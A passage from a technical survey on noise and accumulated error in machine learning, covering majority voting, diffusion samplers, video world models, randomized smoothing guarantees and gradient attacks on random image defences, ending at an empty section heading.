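The vote can still be right when the second term is large, because the right answer only has to be the most common one. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A vote over 25 samples is then right about 85% of the time, and a vote over 101 about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures drop to 15% and 2%, so voting makes the shared error more certain. But if the other 60% is split evenly among six wrong answers, a vote over 25 samples picks the right one more than 90% of the time.

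Voting therefore removes errors that differ from sample to sample and reinforces those that most samples share. It also can't help a model that is no more likely to produce the right answer than any other. In the first version of the graph task, the samples would spread about evenly over the five branches, so the right one would win the vote no more often than the others.

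## Noise and accumulated error in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images and videos by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each step works on the result of the previous one, so an early mistake can affect every later step. The sampler (the procedure that runs the steps) can add fresh noise at every step or use noise only at the start. Both methods can use the same trained network, so researchers can compare them to test whether the fresh noise corrects errors.

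### Removing noise in steps

During training, a program mixes real images with Gaussian noise:

noisy image = √α × clean image + √(1 − α) × noise

As α falls from 1 to nearly 0, the mixture goes from a clean image to almost pure noise. A network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise and moves to higher values of α. At each step, let e be the network's estimate of the noise and x̂ the clean image that this estimate implies. The step from α to a less noisy level α′ is

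next image = √α′ x̂ + √(1 − α′ − σ²) e + σ w

where w is fresh Gaussian noise. As Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Blessing of Randomness*, explain, this formula covers both standard samplers. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) sets σ to zero, so the starting noise determines the final image. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) sets σ² to (1 − α′)/(1 − α) × (1 − α/α′). In a step from α = 0.5 to α′ = 0.6, this makes a third of the remaining noise variance fresh.

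With very small steps, the two samplers become differential equations. Let t be the standard deviation of the noise still in the image, and let s be the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest. In the notation of Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes*, the equations are

without fresh noise: dx = −t s dt

with fresh noise: dx = −2t s dt + √(2t) dW

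Here t runs down to zero, so both equations move the image towards more probable images. The first is an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and the second is a stochastic differential equation (SDE). If the score is exact, both give the same distribution of images at every noise level. The score term is twice as large in the SDE, and the added noise restores the variety that the larger term removes.

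### Why fresh noise can erase an earlier error

Suppose an "image" is a single number, and real images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At noise level 3, the noisy images have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.16. Suppose also that an earlier error has shifted every sample by 3.16, and the remaining steps are exact.

| | At noise level 3 | At the end, no fresh noise | At the end, fresh noise |
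|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total variation distance from the correct distribution | 38% | 38% | 13% |

Without fresh noise, the shift and the spread shrink in the same proportion, so the error stays as large relative to the spread. With fresh noise, the shift shrinks tenfold. The final spread is the same under both samplers, so the error is damped rather than hidden by a wider spread. When two runs use the same noise, the noise cancels and the gap between them also shrinks tenfold. The damping comes from the stronger pull used with fresh noise, which would squeeze the samples too close together if the noise did not spread them out again.

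Nie and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They start two runs of the same sampler from different distributions and measure the difference between the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence shrinks under the SDE but stays constant under the ODE, because the ODE's steps are reversible and so preserve all the information in the starting point, including the error. The proof assumes exact scores.

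They applied the result to image editing, where a user's change leaves a half-noised image unlike those the model normally processes. The stochastic sampler filled in missing areas better with 25 steps than the deterministic one did with 100. The margins were modest. With about 40% of the image missing and the same number of steps, a measure of perceptual error was 0.351 with fresh noise and 0.363 without it.

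Erasing differences is also a drawback in editing, because the user wants to keep some of them. Starting from a higher noise level made the edited images more realistic but less faithful to the original. One of the methods therefore records the noise that would reproduce the original image exactly, then reuses it after the edit. This is a practical use of a same-noise comparison. Nie and colleagues proved that the KL divergence still shrinks.

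### Few steps or many

A real sampler takes steps of finite size and uses the score computed at the start of each step throughout, although the image moves during the step. The resulting discretization error is larger with fresh noise, because the noise moves the image further from the point where the sampler computed the score. For the simplest solvers, Xu and colleagues give a total error proportional to the step size δ for the ODE and to √δ for the SDE. Taking 100 times as many steps therefore reduces this error 100-fold without fresh noise but only tenfold with it.

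Their first theorem combines the two effects. Let D be the total variation distance that has built up before some stretch of the sampling, B a limit on the size of the images, and a the largest error in the network's estimate. Leaving out factors that depend on the length of the stretch, the bounds on the error afterwards are

without fresh noise: B D + O(δ + a)

with fresh noise: (1 − κ) B D + O(√δ + a)

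Here κ is the fraction of the old error that the noise is guaranteed to remove. The ODE does better with few steps, because the √δ term dominates, but the SDE can do better once there are enough steps to make δ negligible. However, the theorem gives little information about the size of the benefit. Xu and colleagues used noise levels between 0.06 and 0.30 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At those levels, κ would be below one in ten billion even if the network's noise estimate never exceeded a length of 1. The evidence for a useful benefit therefore has to come from experiments.

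The Restart sampler removes most of the noise without adding any, then adds a large amount at once and removes it deterministically. It can repeat this cycle of adding and removing noise K times. In the error bound, each cycle shrinks the old error by a constant factor, but the new error grows in proportion to K + 1, so too many cycles increase the total error.

On CIFAR-10 with an older network, Restart matched the best previous stochastic sampler with a tenth of the network evaluations. The table shows results for a stronger network, EDM. Image quality is measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower FID is better.

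| Sampler | Network evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 35 | 1.97 |
| Deterministic | 63 | 1.97 |
| Fresh noise at every step | 35 | 2.45 |
| Fresh noise at every step | 63 | 2.27 |
| Restart | 43 | 1.90 |

Ordinary fresh noise made the stronger network's images worse, and the stronger network worked best with fewer Restart cycles than the older one. A good network accumulates less error for the noise to remove, so adding noise brings less benefit to offset the harm it does.

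Later work has tried to reduce that drawback. *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling* (2025) adds controlled amounts of noise to samplers that take few steps, and *Solving Diffusion Inverse Problems with Restart Posterior Sampling* (2025) uses restarts to repair blurred or incomplete images.

### When the network is wrong

Li and van der Schaar (2023), in *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models*, seem to contradict the claim that fresh noise erases errors. They studied DDPM, which adds noise at every step. Let C be the accumulated error before a step, M the error of the step itself, and C′ the accumulated error afterwards. Their theorem says that

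C′ ≥ C + M

so errors at least add up. It assumes, among other things, that the network's output has the same Gaussian distribution whatever its input.

That assumption excludes the correction that the theorem is supposed to test for. Li and van der Schaar define all three errors as KL divergences, so C′ can never exceed C + M. The sum measures the difference between two distributions over pairs of images, where each pair contains the image before a step and the image after it. C′ measures the difference for the later image alone, and dropping the earlier image can't increase a KL divergence. The theorem can therefore hold only when C′ equals C + M, which means that no step erases any of the error.

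More usefully, they measured the accumulated error and found that it rose during sampling on CIFAR-10 and on small ImageNet images. This can happen even if each step removes some old error, as long as new error is added faster than old error is removed. They then trained the network to reduce the gap between its own partly denoised images and real images with the same amount of noise. The FID fell from 3.61 to 2.93 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.62 to 2.55 on ImageNet.

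*The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (Schaeffer, Rosa and Valle, 2025) explains when fresh noise helps a network that makes mistakes. It uses a parameter γ for the amount of fresh noise, with 0 for the ODE and 1 for the usual SDE. Raising γ removes old error faster, but it also makes the sampler rely more heavily on the score, which multiplies the network's current error by 1 + γ. Fresh noise therefore helps with errors made early in sampling but worsens those made near the end.

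In the one-number example, a small, fixed error in the score at noise level t affects the final result 2/√(1 + t²) times as much with fresh noise as without it. Fresh noise therefore reduces the error's effect at noise levels above 1.73 and increases it at lower levels. The factor is 0.63 at noise level 3 and reaches 2 at the end, because no steps remain to remove the error.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effect of noise differed between trained networks, and linked the differences to when each network's errors occurred. They suggest searching for a limited period late in sampling in which to add fresh noise, ending before the last steps. They also give an example in which noise improves one KL divergence and worsens the other. One divergence gives more weight to the quality of individual samples, and the other to how well the samples cover the variety of the data.

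Yuan, Jeong and Aghazadeh (2026), in *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion*, found the same trade-off in models that replace symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise. Their bound has the form of the noise-floor inequality:

new distance ≤ A × old distance + B × network error

Extra randomness lowers A and raises B. In a test with 15 possible states, the nearly deterministic sampler did better with exact scores, but the more random one did better after the researchers corrupted them.

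On images, a sampler that alternates between nearly deterministic steps and bursts of noise needed up to ten times fewer steps. There was no such benefit for text. One text model starts with hidden words and fills them in over 1,024 steps. Its output had a perplexity of 105 with ordinary sampling, compared with 175 and 357 with two methods that hide some words again and redraw them. Lower perplexity means that another language model can predict the text more easily. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the main errors in text come from choosing several words at once without coordinating them, which extra randomness in each word does not fix.

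### Video and simulated worlds

Video models often generate a few frames at a time, each based on earlier frames. During training, those earlier frames come from real videos, but in use they come from the model and contain its mistakes. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) reports that quality can deteriorate rapidly after tens of generation steps, often ending in random noise or overexposed frames.

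*Clean Forcing* (2026) estimates the total error over K chunks of video to be on the order of K²ε, where each chunk adds an error of ε. If nothing corrects the errors, the first chunk has an error of ε, the second 2ε, and so on. Ten chunks then have a total error of 55ε and twenty have 210ε, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the total.

One remedy is to add noise to the past frames during training but keep the next frame clean as the target, so that the network learns to produce a clean frame from flawed ones. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, used this method in GameNGen, a diffusion model that simulates the video game DOOM in response to a player's key presses. They added Gaussian noise of random strength, up to a level of 0.7, to the encoded past frames and gave the network the noise level as an input.

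The GameNGen researchers also trained a model without adding noise to the past frames, then ran both models on 512 recorded games for up to 64 frames. The model trained without noise lost quality quickly after 10 to 20 frames, while the one trained with noise avoided this collapse. Training with noise helped substantially even when they added none to the past frames during use. GameNGen also generates each frame with DDIM, which adds no fresh noise between steps. The correction therefore comes from what the network learned, as in the noise-trained recurrent networks of Lim and colleagues. The SDE's damping is different because it requires noise while the sampler runs.

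The model corrects the look of the frames much better than it corrects the state of the game. Small differences in movement speed add up, so the simulated game often departs from the recorded one within a few steps, even with noise in training. The frames still look like DOOM. Human raters compared three-second clips of the simulation, taken after five to ten minutes of play, with clips of the real game and picked the real one 50% of the time, no better than chance.

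Adding noise to past frames remains common, and *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists RELIC, HY-WorldPlay and LingBot-World among the systems that do it. But Gaussian noise only roughly imitates a model's own mistakes, as Li and van der Schaar had objected for single images. *Lyra 2.0* (2026), which generates explorable 3D worlds, instead trains on imperfect frames that the model reconstructs in a single denoising step. The model learns to continue from these with clean frames. *SurgVista* (2026) uses a similar single-step method for surgical video and also changes the frames' colour and lighting, to imitate flaws that errors in the encoded frames do not reproduce.

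### Images extended a hundred times

Horváth applied the fit from his language experiments to images that a model repeatedly extends. He started with 100 internet images, each 512 pixels wide. At each of 100 steps, he shifted the image by 16, 32, 64 or 128 pixels and had a diffusion model fill in the exposed strip. He did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and Runway's inpainting model, and measured the distance between the internal representations of pairs of runs.

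The fitted contraction factor λ ranged from 0.30 to 0.82, but the long-run gap was always near 1.3. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the influence of the starting images fades at very different rates across models, but the models settle at about the same distance apart.

A simpler possible explanation for the constant gap is geometric. The representations again have length 1, so the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine similarity (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). Perpendicular vectors are 1.41 apart, and a distance of 1.3 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.16. In high-dimensional space, unrelated vectors are often nearly perpendicular, so two unrelated images might be about 1.3 apart without any repeated generation. Horváth acknowledges this and says a comparison with unrelated, non-generated inputs is needed before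 attributing the gap to the models' dynamics.

The values of λ don't measure recovery from a small disturbance either, for the same reasons as in the language experiments. The original image also leaves the frame after only four steps with shifts of 128 pixels, and after 32 steps with shifts of 16 pixels.

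## Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answer provably survives every disturbance up to a stated size, including the worst that an attacker could choose. The operator adds noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use this procedure:

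1. Make a small batch of copies, such as 100. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and classify the copies. The most common label becomes the candidate.
2. Repeat this with a new and much larger batch, such as 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound p on the share of votes that the candidate would win if the voting went on forever. The bound may be wrong with a small probability α, usually 0.001.
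4. If p is not above one half, abstain.
5. Otherwise, return the label and the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The second batch is necessary because the label that won the first one may have won by chance. The radius is a length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A disturbance of length 1 could turn one value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps out of 255.

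### Where the radius comes from

Suppose the classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies of an image x "cat", and an attacker then moves x by a distance s. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud, and those of the disturbed image form an identical cloud centred a distance s away. The region that the classifier labels "cat" has an unknown shape, but it contains a share p of the first cloud. The guarantee depends on the smallest share of the second cloud that such a region could contain.

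Let u be a noisy copy's position along the line from the first centre to the second, with u = 0 at x. Such a copy is

exp((s u − s²/2)/σ²)

times as common in the second cloud as in the first. This ratio depends only on u and rises with it. In the worst case, the "cat" region therefore contains all the copies with the smallest u, up to a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. (Statisticians know this step as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.) For the region to hold a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at u = σ Φ⁻¹(p). The second centre is closer to that boundary by s, so

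share of "cat" votes after the disturbance ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

"Cat" keeps more than half the votes as long as s is below the radius, σ Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.90 gives a radius of about 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives about 1.16. If the share is 0.90 and the attacker moves the image by 0.3, "cat" still gets at least 75% of the votes.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this is the largest radius that p and σ alone can guarantee. For any longer disturbance, some classifier with the same vote share would change its answer. A particular classifier may still withstand disturbances longer than its radius.

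### How many votes a radius needs

If the true share were p, all n votes would agree with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α shows that n unanimous votes are only enough to conclude that the share is at least α^(1/n). The table gives the largest radius any classifier can get with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on the share | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
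| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the radius. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels, using 100,000 copies. An operator who wants only the label can use 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, but the system then abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving the image, within the certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

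### What the noise damps

The noise masks the disturbance in any single copy. At the edge of the 0.64 radius, an observer who saw one noisy copy could correctly guess whether it came from the original image or the disturbed one at most 74% of the time.

In the linear system of the first section, averaging removed the masking and exposed the full disturbance. With voting, the vote share's response to a disturbance is damped even after averaging, because the overlap between the clouds limits how fast the share can change. With σ = 0.5, moving an image by 0.01 changes the share by at most 0.8 percentage points, whereas the original classifier could switch completely from "cat" to "dog" over the same distance.

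The guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. When p, the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, is 0.90, it may mislabel a single copy one time in ten with no attacker present, and half the time at the edge of the radius. Without noise, the original classifier is as fragile as before.

Smoothing doesn't always make even the vote more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that if a two-label classifier has a flat boundary, the vote agrees with the classifier everywhere, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. Smoothing can help when the boundary is jagged, because small pockets of the wrong label near an image contain few of its noisy copies and so have little effect on the vote.

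The guarantee assumes fresh noise, since an attacker who knows a fixed seed can tailor an attack to those noise samples. It also assumes that every noisy copy is counted. Suppose an operator discards nine in ten copies because the classifier is unsure about them, and the classifier labels 90% of the rest "cat". Only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labeled "cat". The guarantee must be derived from that 9%, because changing the image also changes how many copies are kept.

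Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give an example in which the leading label wins 58% of the surviving votes. With σ = 1, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Calculating each label's share from all the copies, including the discarded ones, gives the correct radius of 0.10. Khilji et al. also tested AuditVotes, a released system with a confidence filter, and found that labels changed within the radii the usual formula gives when it counts only the surviving votes.

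### Noise inside the network

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantees of this kind. Its method, PixelDP, can add noise to the image or at a layer inside the network, and it averages the label scores over many random draws of the noise.

When noise is added inside the network, the guarantee depends on the layers before the noise. Let Δ be their sensitivity, the most their output can move when the input moves by 1. A disturbance of length s can then move that output by up to Δs, so noise of strength σ there gives the same guarantee as noise of strength σ/Δ added to the image. The guarantee therefore requires a known upper bound on Δ.

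Training tends to increase Δ. A network can reduce its errors by enlarging the signal before the noise is added. This reduces the noise's effect but also enlarges any disturbance. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by rescaling or correcting the early weights during training so that Δ stays fixed, for example at 1 or below. The later layers need no limit, because they receive only the noisy values and can't separate the two clouds better than those values allow. A connection that carries clean values around the noise layer would break the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early, since multiplying the sensitivities of many layers gives a very loose bound.

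PixelDP calculates its guarantee with differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any single record. It treats pixels as the records. The resulting bound is valid but looser than necessary. For example, with two labels and noise 6.2 times as large as the greatest shift, PixelDP requires the winning label to have an average score of 74%, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues requires only 56%.

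For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise in a small separate network placed in front of an existing classifier. They certified 60% of test images as correct against disturbances of length 0.1, but ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

### An attacker who reacts

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and an attacker can watch the result of one before disturbing the next observation. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extends the guarantee to this case. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the noisy observation without a vote. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the length of all the disturbances taken together as one vector. In the video game Pong, the attacker could save most of this budget for the moments when the ball nears the paddle.

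The earlier derivation fails if the attacker reacts to what the agent does. Suppose the attacker shifts the second observation only when the first noise draw pushed the agent to the left. Over the two steps, half of the cloud of noisy observations then moves and half stays in place. The result is not a shifted copy of the original cloud, so the formula for two identical clouds doesn't apply.

Kumar and colleagues solve this in two steps. They first show that an attacker who makes random choices is no stronger than the best one who doesn't. They then prove that the guarantee against any reacting attacker is no worse than the guarantee against a very simple one, who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. That attacker does produce a shifted copy of the cloud. If the undisturbed agent reaches some total reward with probability p, the chance of reaching it under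 attack is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

If 99% of undisturbed episodes reach the target, at least 91% still do when B = σ, and at least 63% when B = 2σ.

This guarantee covers the total reward, so individual actions may change. Methods that certify each action separately, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, can lose their guarantee on the total when a single step fails. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, Kumar and colleagues guaranteed a higher average reward against any attacker within the budget than undefended agents earned under an actual attack.

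However, the budget B covers the whole episode, so an attacker who spreads it evenly over 100 steps can move each observation by only B/10. The protection also comes from masking, since the agent never takes a vote. The guarantee limits how much an attacker can change the odds of success, but it doesn't imply that a disturbed run returns to its original course.

### Accuracy, training and per-pixel attacks

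More noise increases the radius for a given vote share but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of ImageNet test images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct label and a large enough radius, was at best 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The paper's summary table lists 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, but the largest radius that 100,000 votes can give at that noise level is 1.91, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.

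The theorem holds for any classifier, but it usually helps little if the classifier was trained without noise, because too few votes go to the correct label. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested this with σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Training with noise raised the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and from 0.4% to 56.5% on ImageNet. Alternatively, a diffusion model can remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it.

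Smoothing gives weak protection against attacks that change every pixel slightly. Changing each of d numbers by e produces a disturbance of length e√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers a change of two-thirds of a brightness step, out of 255, in every value. To cover 8 steps with a vote share of 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, or five times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, but √d also grows with image size, which offsets that gain. Lecuyer and colleagues concluded that their bounds for per-pixel attacks were too loose for a practical defence.

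### Choosing the noise for each image

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses the loss of accuracy by choosing σ separately for each image. The guarantee could fail if a disturbance changed the chosen σ, because the two clouds would then have different widths. The method therefore also smooths the network that chooses σ, which gives a radius within which the choice can't change. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's. Each vote gets half of the permitted error probability.

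On ImageNet, the dual system reached a certified accuracy of 48.0% at radius 1, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method with variable noise. In the same paper, a fixed σ of 0.5 reached 52.4% and did better than the dual system at every tested radius up to 1.5. At radius 2, the dual system certifies 17.0% and a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing, but a fixed σ of 1 certifies 24.0%. The benefit on ImageNet is therefore that one system covers both small and large radii. On CIFAR-10, the dual system beat every fixed setting at radius 2, with 6.7% against 4.9% for the best of them, although its classifier had received extra training. It took about 60% longer per image than ordinary smoothing.

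### Calculating the vote instead of taking it

Lin and colleagues try to remove the noisy training and most of the computation. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, runs the classifier once on the clean image. It uses the network's slopes there to estimate how noise would spread the label scores, fits a simple probability distribution to that estimate, and draws the votes from the distribution.

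This reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds and made certification up to 494 times faster on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. With σ = 0.5 and no noisy training, Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy at radius 1 of 75.2% on CIFAR-10 and 46.5% on ImageNet. Ordinary smoothing with noisy training reached 21.8% and 34.6%.

These radii don't carry the same guarantee, because they don't allow for errors in the fitted distribution. The confidence bound accounts only for the limited number of votes drawn from that distribution. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the final fit, with a constant that depends on the image, but they don't bound the error from using the slopes at one point to predict the effect of large noise.

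Their results suggest this second error is large. For classifiers trained without noise, the vote over real noisy copies was right on 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the calculated vote was right on 85.4% at the same noise level. The two votes must disagree on most images, so a proof about the real vote can't certify the calculated one.

### Guarantees without noise

A network can also have a guaranteed radius without randomness. If moving the input by s can't change the gap between the top two scores by more than Ks, the label can't change until s reaches the gap divided by K. One run of the network is then enough to certify an image, with no sampling error. Finding a small K is hard, since multiplying the sensitivities of many layers usually gives a huge number.

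In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network in which no layer can enlarge a disturbance. Its weight matrices rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and it combines information from different parts of the image by shifting values to neighbouring positions. The design scales to two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues argue that even smoothing's 0.1% error rate is too high where a guarantee must be absolute.

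On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing still certifies far more images.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing may lead partly because it can use large existing classifiers and denoisers, whereas LipNeXt needs a network trained under its own constraints.

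The results are much closer for small disturbances on CIFAR-10. With extra synthetic training images, LipNeXt classified 92.7% of clean images correctly and certified 55.8% at radius 0.42. Smoothing with a denoiser and σ = 0.25 classified 86.6% of clean images correctly and certified 57.0% at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, but it needed 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

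## Random defences and the attacks used to test them

Unlike randomized smoothing, most random defences have no proof of robustness. The evidence for them is that some attack failed, which can happen because the classifier resists it or because the attack was weak. Many of these defences pre-process each image by randomly rotating, resizing, cropping or blurring it before classification.

### Projected gradient descent

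The usual test is projected gradient descent (PGD), which turns the one-step FGSM attack into a longer search. The attacker knows the network's weights and proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
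4. If any value is now further than ε from where it started, move it back to that limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, often 100 times or more.

A common choice for ε is 8 brightness steps out of 255.

A random defence disrupts step 2 because each gradient comes from a single random draw. One gradient may be for the image rotated 40 degrees to the left, and the next for the image rotated 10 degrees to the right. If a pixel's gradient varies between draws with a standard deviation ten times its average, a single draw gives the right direction for that pixel only 54% of the time.

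Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over m fresh draws before each move:

direction = sign of (gradient for draw 1 + … + gradient for draw m)/m

Averaging over m draws shrinks the noise by a factor of √m. In the example, ten draws raise the chance of finding the right direction from 54% to 62%, and 100 draws raise it to 84%. The attacker has to know how the defence generates its randomness, but not which draw it will use.

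### Defences that failed in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the attacker's gradients unreliable but does not remove the damaging inputs. New attacks defeated six of these defences completely and one partially.

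One of the six defences resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with zeros at a random position. Under its designers' strongest attack, the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally labelled correctly. That attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the designers called using a larger set "computationally impossible". An attack using EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The EOT attack needed only 30 random draws per step from the 12,528 possible patterns, because a disturbance that works on a moderate number of patterns usually works on the others too.

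Another defence switched off hidden units at random. Its designers had tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an attack with many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. A third defence combined random cropping with methods that rebuild parts of the image, and its designers had reported over 60% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues also reduced this to 0%, although their attack had to approximate some operations that have no usable gradient.

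### More steps instead of more draws

These results made EOT a standard part of testing. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) examined whether the earlier successful attacks had needed it. They reran those attacks with one random draw per step, changing only settings such as the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Gradients per image with EOT | Success | Gradients per image without EOT | Success |
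|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random switching-off of units | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Detector that tests images with noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

One defence rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Attacks that used 50 gradients per image succeeded every time, whether they took 50 steps with one random rotation per step or 10 steps with five.

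The single-pixel example shows how this can happen. An attack that takes 1,000 steps with one draw each moves the pixel the right way in 54% of them. If the average gradient stays the same and the limit ε is ignored, the pixel ends up displaced in the right direction with probability 99.4%. Using the same 1,000 gradients for 100 steps of ten draws each gives 99.2%. The random errors in the single-draw attack average out over its many steps. To cover the same distance, it needs steps only a third as long, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that attacks without EOT work better with small steps.

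Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several random draws, did help the attack against heavier noise. Gao and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, trying to force a chosen label. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it averaged ten draws per step and on 34.8% when it used one.

So noisy gradients only partly explain why the early tests overestimated the defences. Some of the defences would have failed against an ordinary attack that ran for longer.

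### Training the model to ignore the noise

Strong random pre-processing also ruins accuracy on ordinary images, so designers usually train the classifier on images that have gone through it. The classifier learns to give the same answer whichever random transformation is applied. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection, because if the transformation no longer affects the answer, attacking the defended classifier is the same as attacking the original one.

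In Gao and colleagues' theoretical example, the input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one label and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the label from the number's sign. The attacker can move the number by up to 1, and the defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The last column below shows robustness, which they measure as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The column before it follows from their formulas.

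| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct with and without attack | Share that stays correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 50% | 70.4% |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76.0% | 50% | 65.8% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |

In every row, 50% of all inputs survive the attack, so the random shift saved none. Measured robustness still rises from 59.4% to 70.4% with the shift, because the measure leaves out inputs that were misclassified before the attack, and the shift causes more of these errors. Retraining and voting then remove the apparent gain.

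Experiments on real images show a similar pattern. In the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, a CIFAR-10 classifier that had not trained on noise was 14.7% accurate on images with added noise (σ = 0.25), close to the 10% expected from guessing. An attack aimed at a chosen label succeeded 1.1% of the time. After the classifier trained on the noise, its accuracy rose to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. Gao and colleagues also tested up to six of the 25 transformations in BaRT, a defence that applies several at random. After training on these transformations, accuracy on a ten-label subset of ImageNet passed 90%, but attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

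For smoothing, though, training with noise did not remove all of the protection. Among the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack succeeded 63.1% of the time at σ = 0.12 but only 12.3% at σ = 1. Part of that drop may reflect lower accuracy, which fell from 83.6% to 56.7%, and part may be real damping by the vote over noisy copies. The one-number example can't show such damping because its two labels meet at a single point. This makes its boundary flat, and Cohen and colleagues found that smoothing changes nothing when the boundary is flat.

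### Repeated attempts

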